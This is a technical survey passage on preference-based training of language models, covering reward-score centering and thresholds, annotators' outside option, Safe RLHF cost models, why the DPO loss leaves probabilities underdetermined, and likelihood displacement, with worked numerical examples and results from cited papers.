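Centering does harm because a prompt's average score reflects how easy the prompt is to answer well, as well as an arbitrary constant. Suppose that two responses to an easy question score 8 and 7, and its references average 7. Two responses to a hard question score 3 and 1, and its references average 1. The original scores rank both answers to the easy question first. Subtracting the reference averages gives 1 and 0 for the easy question and 2 and 0 for the hard one, so an answer to the hard question now ranks first, even if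 both answers to the easy one are better.

The HelpSteer results fit this explanation. About 26% of the variation in the human ratings was between prompts. After centering, the 454 selected responses included 29 to 102 fewer from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates. For the reward model with the largest loss, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The added responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the dropped ones had 3.31, so the average for the whole selection fell by half the difference, or 0.33.

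Three of the six reward models had learned only from comparisons, which don't determine the level, but their levels were still informative. Centering lowered their performance by 0.15 to 0.33 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for the three that had learned from ratings. This is probably because a network uses the same features to score responses to every prompt, so features of good answers raise scores on all prompts. Comparison data don't guarantee this, and the levels also varied in ways that human ratings did not. In HelpSteer2, average human ratings differed between prompts by little more than chance would produce, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Published reward models also tended to give lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated those responses about the same as others.

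Subtracting the average removes both the useful and the spurious variation. The researchers tried several corrections that give the reference average its own weight, but none clearly beat the original scores. They also did not show that better selection produces a better language model. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data filtered by either the original or the adjusted scores, judges found no difference between the two versions. But neither version clearly beat the starting model, so the test may have been too insensitive to detect one.

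### Thresholds and the least bad response

Some decisions need a cut-off, such as whether to keep a training example, pass a hard question to a stronger model or block an unsafe answer. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) keeps a preferred response only if a panel of models scores it at least 0.85, with the same cut-off for every prompt. With a Bradley-Terry reward, the same cut-off could admit a poor response to one prompt and exclude an excellent response to another.

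*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that turns reward scores into probabilities before developers use them for routing or safety checks. This step requires labels on single responses, and one conversion formula for all prompts can't remove a constant that differs between prompts. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that predicted probabilities of rankings match how often those rankings occur. For example, the favoured response should win 70% of the comparisons in which its predicted chance of winning is 70%. These predictions depend only on differences in scores, so a reward model can be calibrated in this sense whatever the level of its scores.

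A threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of the HelpSteer2 responses for five of the six models. The responses in the two datasets come from different sources, so some of this change may reflect a real difference in quality.

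Best-of-n sampling has no cut-off, so it returns the least bad response when all n are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests this kind of selection on 500 role-playing questions, each with 5 to 10 responses labeled good, normal or bad. A Bradley-Terry reward model's top choice was bad for about 46% of the questions, while a random choice would have been bad for about 69%. The results don't distinguish questions with only bad responses from those where the reward model overlooked a better one.

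### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose collecting the missing information along with the comparisons. Annotators may choose one of the responses or reject them all by choosing an "outside option". The method comes from economists' models of consumer choice, in which a shopper can leave without buying anything.

Let the outside option have its own score, which depends on how demanding annotators are about the prompt. Only differences matter, so Rho and Lee measure every response's score R relative to the outside option, whose own score then becomes zero. With J responses, the chance that an annotator chooses response i is

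$$P_i = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 at the bottom is e⁰, the term for the outside option. Adding a constant to the scores of all the responses doesn't change that term, so it changes the predicted chance of rejection. This table shows the effect with two responses whose scores always differ by 1:

| Scores | First chosen | Second chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
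| 3 and 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 and 0 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| −1 and −2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

Annotators who choose a response pick the first one 73% of the time in every row, so ordinary comparisons could not tell the rows apart. The rejection rate can. Dividing the chance of choosing a response by the chance of rejection, P₀, and taking the logarithm gives the score exactly:

$$R(x,y_i) = \log \frac{P_i}{P_0}$$

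In the comparison graph, the outside option is an extra dot with a known value, linked to every response that annotators judge for the prompt. A score above zero means that an annotator who is offered only that response would accept it more than half of the time. The standard for accepting a response can still vary between prompts. People may demand more from a factual answer than from a poem, so a factual answer and a poem with the same score are equally acceptable given what people expect of each, but not necessarily equally good.

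The zero point is correct only if the dataset keeps rejections at their natural frequency. If a developer discards half of them at random to balance the data, the formula raises every score by log 2, or 0.69. Some developers discard all of them. Rho and Lee note that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of comparisons, could report that neither response was valid, but the developers excluded those records.

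Their experiment shows why a cut-off at zero isn't enough for best-of-n sampling. A false acceptance occurs when the selected response scores above zero but is unacceptable. As n rose from 1 to 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average true quality of the selected responses improved. On a hard prompt, every extra bad response is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 5% with one bad response but 81% with 32.

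Rho and Lee therefore raise the cut-off as n grows. They collect scores on hard prompts and find the share F(0) that fall at or below zero. For n responses, they choose the cut-off τ so that the highest of n scores stays at or below it equally often:

$$F(\tau)^n = F(0)$$

If F(0) is 95%, a batch of 32 needs a cut-off that only about 0.16% of single responses exceed. In the experiment, the system generated 16 responses, stopped if the best one passed the cut-off, and otherwise generated 16 more. False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63. But the share of acceptable responses that the system accepted also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%.

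The comparison method used the same kind of reward model with a cut-off of zero, so the 70% reduction measures the benefit of the stricter cut-off. The outside option makes such a cut-off meaningful, but the experiment doesn't show that this approach works better than fitting a threshold to a Bradley-Terry reward with separate labels. The setting was also narrow. A language model with 270 million parameters completed IMDB film reviews, and a completion counted as acceptable if it was positive. A sentiment classifier with added random noise replaced the human annotators. This noise followed the distribution that the formula assumes, but the noise in real annotators' judgments may not.

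Their standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses its arena votes to follow pairs of unchanged language models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. In Rho and Lee's formula, if ties count as acceptances, that increase has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.50. Relative judgements were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

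Individual voters became stricter over time, so a change in who voted was not the only cause. The rise also remained after the researchers controlled for the difficulty and language of the prompts. Estimating each month's effect from other pairs of unchanged models removed most of the rise, cutting the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who combines acceptability labels from different years could correct the zero point in the same way, by including some fixed responses in every round of labelling.

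### Other anchors for a reward model

The simplest anchor is a single constant for the whole reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an early example. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. After fitting the reward model to these rankings, the researchers shifted its scores so that human-written answers scored zero on average. Zero then corresponds to the average human-written answer across prompts, but each prompt keeps its own constant. Because the shift is the same for every response, it doesn't change which ones a filter keeps. Subtracting a running average of the scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the remedies for Bradley-Terry's limitations, also removes only one overall constant.

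Regression on ratings fixes the reward's level for each prompt as well as its scale, to the extent that raters score consistently. Accurate ratings also imply accurate comparisons, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves by bounding the error in the predicted win probability. If two scores are each within 0.2 of their true values, their difference is off by at most 0.4, and because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, the predicted win probability is off by at most 0.1. Accurate comparisons don't imply accurate ratings, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

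The target has to contain absolute information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried regression with a target of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the dispreferred one. This fixes the level, but every pair then averages 0.5, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless. At 1.7 billion parameters, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.054, hardly better than the 3.042 from Bradley-Terry training and well below the 3.222 from training on real ratings.

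Coarser labels can also set the level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a language model to assign probabilities to the scores 1 to 9. Without quality labels, training raises the chance that the preferred response outscores the other. Although the scale is bounded, this pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the other towards 1, even if both are good. The quality labels tie bad responses to scores of 1 to 3, normal ones to 4 to 6 and good ones to 7 to 9. A dataset with these labels can also include pairs that have only a preference.

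In a test with 100 good and 100 bad responses chosen by experts, the version without labels already scored most good responses above 5 and most bad ones below. Adding the labels moved the good responses to scores of 7 to 9 and the bad ones to 1 to 3. The measured gap between confidence and accuracy in predicting the three levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. With the labels, the top choice was bad for about 41% of the role-playing questions, compared with 44% without them and 46% for the Bradley-Terry model. The labels therefore made the scores much more meaningful but only slightly improved the choice of the best response, which depends only on the order of the scores.

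*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses labels to fix only the boundary between safe and unsafe. It trains an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model C for harm. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe and also say which of two responses is more harmful. If y₁ is the more harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

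where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores a constant added to both costs. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. They are equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero, so they do the same job as the outside option. In the first of three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' safety label for 95.6% of test responses. In the next two rounds it matched for about 85%.

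*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term forces the cost model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost, and gives examples of safe responses that a Safe RLHF cost model classified as unsafe. It proposes a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels instead. In principle, the terms of the loss don't have to conflict, since costs of −3 and −1 satisfy the comparison and both safety labels. But a real cost model makes errors, and the comparison term can push the cost of a borderline safe response above zero.

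Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin that developers choose, at or below zero. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple whenever that sum exceeds zero. Adding a constant to every cost can therefore change the policy, because it changes whether the limit is met and so how large the multiple becomes. If the multiple were fixed, the constant would cancel. After three rounds, which also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

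A limit on the average cost does not limit how often harm occurs. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* starts from the stricter requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero, but limits the average instead because the stricter requirement is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

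## What does direct preference optimization leave free in the model?

The constant that comparisons leave free in a reward model doesn't change the policy that RLHF aims for. In DPO, however, the scores are the policy's own log probabilities relative to the reference model, so the comparisons also leave free how much probability the compared responses should have in total.

### How the normalizing constant cancels

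Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalized objective of RLHF. For one prompt, the policy should maximize the average, over its own responses, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize. Writing r/β as the logarithm of e^(r/β) then puts everything inside one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

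This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't generally sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so the optimal policy is π\*.

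Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to add up. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

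Replacing π\* with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. The term β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward.

Z(x) was the only part of the formula that involved responses outside the pair. Without it, the loss for one record depends on just two of the policy's probabilities.

### Two policies with the same loss

Multiplying the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same factor k adds log k to both log probabilities. This cancels in the difference, so the loss doesn't change. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They point out that the size of each update also depends only on the difference. Once the difference favors the preferred response strongly enough, the updates become very small, even if both responses have become improbable.

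Suppose that a model can give four responses to a dangerous request, and that the only label says A is better than B. The table shows the reference model and two policies that training might produce, with β set to 1:

| | Reference | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear refusal | 50% | 66.7% | 10% |
| B: curt refusal | 30% | 13.3% | 2% |
| C: harmful compliance | 15% | 15% | 83% |
| D: nonsense | 5% | 5% | 5% |
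| Odds of A over B | 1.67 | 5 | 5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.08 | 1.20 |

Both policies triple the odds of A over B, which corresponds to a 75% chance that A wins, so they have the same loss. Policy P moves probability from the curt refusal to the clear one. Policy Q makes both refusals rare and complies with the request 83% of the time. Q is also much further from the reference model, but the DPO loss has no KL term to penalize this. Although the derivation starts with a KL penalty, the loss keeps only the comparison with the reference model on the two labelled responses.

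More labels for the same pair would not help choose between P and Q. If 75% of a large number of judges preferred A, both would minimize the average loss exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the more general point that, even with unlimited data, the DPO solution can be arbitrary on responses that the data-collecting policy never produces.

### Does reinforcement learning rule out the bad policies?

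In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO permits solutions that RLHF excludes. According to their theorem, every policy that developers can reach by fitting a reward model to the data and then maximizing the penalized reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do some policies that they cannot reach this way.

Every RLHF solution is also a DPO solution. An RLHF solution is the optimal policy for a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible. That policy's implicit reward differs from the reward model only by a constant for each prompt, so the two make the same predictions and have the same loss. No policy can have a lower loss, because every implicit reward is itself a possible reward model.

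For the other half of the theorem, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of 0, and the only label says that the first beats the second. If a policy gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever b is 0 and a is positive. A policy that gives the three responses 10%, 0% and 90% therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can't produce that policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so the third response, whose reference probability is zero, stays at zero. RLHF instead gives the first response 100%.

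The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If the reference model gives every response some probability, and the reward model can represent any set of scores, the two sets in the theorem are the same. This follows from the derivation above, since any policy is then the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. Policies P and Q, for example, are the optimal policies for these two sets of rewards:

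| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards that lead to P | 0.29 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards that lead to Q | −1.61 | −2.71 | 1.71 | 0 |

Both sets predict that A beats B 75% of the time. RLHF would therefore also produce policy Q if its reward model happened to score harmful compliance 3.3 points above a clear refusal, and neither method's objective rules this out.

The methods do differ in how easily they reach such a policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that if a reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Bounding the scores this way also means that RLHF can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(2R/β). With β at 1 and scores between −1 and 1, that maximum is 7.4. Policy Q multiplies the odds of harmful compliance over a clear refusal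 by 27.7, so RLHF cannot reach it with these settings. Such a bound is realistic for RLHF because developers often clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no natural limit.

RLHF also generates responses from the policy during training. A policy close to Q would comply with harmful requests in most of its samples. The reward model would score each sample, and each would count towards the KL penalty. DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the preference dataset.

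Song and colleagues object that the example of Xu and colleagues needs unanimous preferences and a very inaccurate implicit reward, and they construct one that needs neither. The reference model can again produce only two of three responses. If β is 1 and the policy's implicit reward is only 0.05 too low for each of those two, each has 95.1% of its optimal probability, and the third response receives the remaining 4.9% of the total probability. Because the third response's reference probability is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

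The KL divergence is again infinite because the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a million, the response would add only about 0.5 to the divergence. But a model that gives a nonsensical answer to one request in twenty is still a bad model, even though its implicit reward was almost right on everything the data covered. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on this construction if its reward model could output unlimited scores.

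Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by training small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. The preference comparisons covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 11% to 23%. PPO's reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The reference probability was well above zero in this experiment, so the result doesn't depend on the loophole in the theorem.

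Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite when they trained GPT-2-large, an early language model, to complete film reviews positively. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher average reward than PPO, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one. But their data covered the model's likely responses unusually well. For each of 25,000 review openings, they sampled four completions from the model itself and compared all six pairs, so the comparisons linked all four.

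### What the lowest possible loss allows

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) works out which policies minimize the DPO loss on a typical dataset. It assumes that every response appears in only one pair, with one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Training can then adjust each pair without affecting the others.

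A single label is always unanimous, so the best odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one are infinite. Their Proposition 1 states that this holds for every pair at once, whatever the value of β. Corollary 1 describes all the policies that achieve the minimum:

- every dispreferred response has a probability of zero
- every preferred response has a probability above zero

There are no other conditions, so the preferred responses can have a total probability of one in a billion, with the rest on responses that appear nowhere in the data. In the four-response example, a policy that gives A 1%, B 0% and C 99% is a perfect solution. Fisch and colleagues describe this as an unusual kind of overfitting, in which a model fits the training data perfectly but almost never produces anything like the good responses in it.

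Fisch and colleagues argue that β can slow the approach to such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination". Let Δ be the rise in the log odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one since the start of training. The size of an update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is never zero. It can, however, become small enough that the difference no longer matters. When Δ reaches 20, this quantity is 0.012 with β at 0.1, but only 0.000000002 with β at 1. In a training run of realistic length, a large β therefore does limit how far apart the two responses move. It still doesn't limit how far they move together, because changing both log probabilities equally leaves Δ the same.

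When judges disagree, the loss rules out zero probabilities but still doesn't determine how large the probabilities are. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers data in which every response has some chance of winning, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. A policy that minimizes the loss must then give a positive probability to every response in the data, provided the reference model does. These probabilities can still be tiny. If 75% of judges prefer A, a policy that gives A 0.005% and B 0.001% has the right odds and is as good a solution as P.

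### Flexible policies and unfinished training

These results describe which policies the loss can't distinguish. Training starts at the reference model, follows one path and stops long before the optimum, so it may never come near most of these policies.

Gradient descent can take a harmless path even when the policy is completely flexible. Suppose each of the four responses has its own softmax input. A gradient step on the label "A beats B" raises A's input, lowers B's by the same amount, and does not change the inputs of C and D. When the odds of A over B reach 5, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 69.9%, 14.0%, 12.1% and 4.0%. Harmful compliance has become less common, and A's probability approaches 100% with further training. Policy Q has the same loss as a policy on this path, but plain gradient descent from the reference model never reaches Q.

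Real networks share parameters between responses, which affects how training changes their probabilities. Suppose instead that the softmax inputs depend on two features, whether a response refuses and whether it explains itself fully. A has both features, B only refuses, C only explains, and D does neither. Because A and B both refuse, the label contains no information about refusing, and training only increases the weight on explaining. When the odds of A over B reach 5, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 65.2%, 13.0%, 19.6% and 2.2%. The loss is 0.288 again, but harmful compliance has risen from 15% to 19.6%. The loss doesn't fix the rate of harmful compliance, so the shared features and the starting point determined it.

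Shared features can also help training generalize to responses outside the comparisons. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but the comparisons covered all 16 features, and both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly raised the best response's probability.

A follow-up experiment removed the shared features and used 500 responses, half of which appeared in no comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the uncompared half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Plain gradient descent could not have caused this rise if the probabilities started out uniform and each response had its own softmax input. For each comparison, it raises one response's input and lowers the other's by the same amount, which can't bring the compared responses'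 total probability below its starting value. Some other detail of the setup, such as the optimizer, must have contributed.

A language model can move far from the reference even when training stops early. Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using a single pass through the preference data. After DPO, the KL divergence from the reference model was 44.9 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69.0 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller model's divergence was at least 0.85 per token. This means that, on average, it gave the tokens it chose more than twice the probability that the reference model gave them. Training was meant to cause some of this change, and a KL divergence doesn't show whether the new responses are bad.

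The DPO loss doesn't fix the combined probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that this probability gradually falls during training. Other responses must therefore gain probability, although this measurement doesn't show which ones.

Based on a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues argue that pairs of similar responses deteriorate fastest, so stopping even earlier to protect them would undertrain the model on the other pairs.

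### What full coverage would restore

If comparisons determined the reward differences between all possible responses to a prompt, DPO would leave none of the model's probabilities for those responses free. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any reference model that gives every response a positive probability. If two policies imply the same reward differences, the probabilities in one equal those in the other multiplied by a common factor. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the factor is 1 and the policies are identical.

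In the four-response example, suppose that A beats B 75% of the time and beats C and D 90% of the time each. With β at 1, the only policy that fits these rates is A 80.4%, B 16.1%, C 2.7% and D 0.9%. The labels don't specify absolute probabilities, but the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines them, only because the comparisons now include every response.

Song and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for imperfect data. Their condition, global coverage, is that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. If DPO's average squared error on the reference model's responses is ε, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C√ε. For language models, this guarantee is almost useless because C is so large. A policy could put all its probability on the response that the reference model considers least likely, so C must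 be at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10²⁴⁹ for 53-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Weaker coverage may be enough when responses share features. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) requires the candidate responses to each prompt to include at least two that differ sufficiently in the features the model uses, in every direction that comparisons could identify. In the two-feature example, comparing A with B determines the weight on explaining, and comparing A with C would determine the weight on refusing. If A beat C 90% of the time, the four probabilities would be 80.8%, 16.2%, 2.7% and 0.3%. Nonsense would become rarer even though no judge had seen it. This works only if the features capture what makes responses good or bad, and nobody can list a large network's features to check that they do.

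Coverage also doesn't guarantee that the unique solution is good. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assume that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison, which gives IPO, the alternative to DPO with bounded rewards, exactly one optimal policy. But when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, that policy depends on how often each response appears. They construct a consistent set of preferences with a clear best response and show that changing the sampling frequencies can move that response to any rank except last.

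No dataset can compare every response, so proposed fixes add a term that covers responses outside the labelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match a reward model's scores, which are available for any response. Guo and colleagues restore a part of the loss that needs no preference labels.

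## Does the preferred response become less likely, and is that bad?

The DPO loss allows the preferred and dispreferred responses to both become less likely, and in many training runs they do. Whether this is harmful depends on which responses become more likely instead.

### What counts as likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this phenomenon likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset D:

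$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The definition also covers a single record whose preferred response loses probability. It compares the end of training with the start, so a drop from a mid-training peak counts only if the final probability is below the initial one.

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Razin and colleagues found both kinds in experiments that each trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as lowercase "yes". When the smaller OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of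 "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

### What researchers have measured

Pal and colleagues reported in February 2024 that preferred responses became less likely during preference training, and three more papers reported the same in April. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Under DPO, the log probability of the correct solutions fell, especially if the model had first learned to imitate them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, found a similar pattern when they trained a Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. Preferred and rejected responses both lost probability if supervised fine-tuning came first. Without that step, the probabilities showed little trend, and the preferred responses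 stayed above their starting level.

The third paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that preferred responses can become more or less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tracked the probabilities of responses held out of training. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset, both the preferred and dispreferred responses lost probability. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability and the dispreferred ones lost it.

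Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite on UltraFeedback. In *DPO-Shift*, they trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, and the average log probability of both the preferred and rejected responses fell on the test set. The Mistral, Llama and Qwen models had all been trained on the same conversations, UltraChat, before preference training. The choice of datasets therefore doesn't determine whether preferred responses become less likely.

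Once a preferred response starts to lose probability, it may keep losing it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. *BPO* (2025) describes this loss of probability as frequent, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still treat it as a critical problem for direct preference methods.

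Some papers use "displacement" more loosely than Razin and colleagues do. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports displacement in InternVL3, a family of models that answer questions about images. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the reward of the dispreferred responses ended near −25. With β at 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the preferred responses' log probability was about 20 higher than under the reference model. Their probability had fallen from its peak but was still far higher than before training, so this was not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

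### When a fall is unavoidable

Some of the fall follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues consider the average log ratio of the policy to the reference model, over responses that the reference model generates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big) \le 0$$

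The ratio π/π_ref averages 1 over these responses, because weighting it by π_ref and summing gives the policy's total probability, which is 1. The logarithm of a number is never greater than the number minus 1, so the average log ratio is at most zero. It equals zero only if the policy hasn't changed.

This rule applies even to a good policy. Policy P in the earlier four-response example only moved probability from the curt refusal to the clear one, but its average log ratio over the reference model's responses is still −0.10, because the curt refusal's large proportional loss outweighs the clear refusal's smaller gain.

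Whether the preferred responses must fall depends on how their distribution, p_w, compares with the reference model. Their average change in log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The average rises only if training brings the policy closer to the distribution of preferred responses than the reference model was. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model then matches that distribution, the first term is zero and any change to the policy lowers the average. In that case, DPO makes the preferred responses less likely even if it works as intended.

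Tajwar and colleagues object that real training rarely meets this condition. Fine-tuning doesn't exactly reproduce the distribution of preferred responses, and in many pipelines both responses are samples from the reference model. They also saw preferred responses become less likely when the condition didn't hold. A near match still matters because the first term is the largest possible rise in the likelihood of preferred responses, and fine-tuning on those responses shrinks it.

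A different rule applies when developers sample both responses from the reference model and keep every pair. The preferred and dispreferred responses together are then distributed like the reference model's output, although neither group is by itself. Let Δ_w and Δ_l be their average changes in log probability. The inequality gives

$$\Delta_w + \Delta_l = -2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big) \le 0$$

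The preferred responses can therefore rise only if the dispreferred ones fall by at least as much. Suppose training widens the gap between them by 6, so that Δ_w − Δ_l = 6. If the KL divergence is 2, the preferred responses rise by 1 and the dispreferred ones fall by 5. If it is 4, the preferred responses fall by 1 and the dispreferred ones fall by 7. The preferred responses fall whenever the KL divergence exceeds half the increase in the gap.

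These results describe averages over the whole distribution. A model can memorize a small training set and raise the probability of every preferred response in it, while the average over new responses falls. The rule for pairs also requires the responses to follow the reference distribution, so it fails if developers select the best and worst of many samples, or pair equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers as Pang and colleagues did.

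### One string and all the responses like it

The probability of one exact string says little about how a model behaves. If a response has 200 tokens and each token's probability falls from 80% to 76%, the whole response becomes nearly 30,000 times less likely. But users care whether the model gives a good answer, not whether it reproduces one particular wording. The relevant quantity is the total probability of a class of responses, such as all clear refusals or all correct solutions:

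$$\pi(C\mid x)=\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y\mid x)$$

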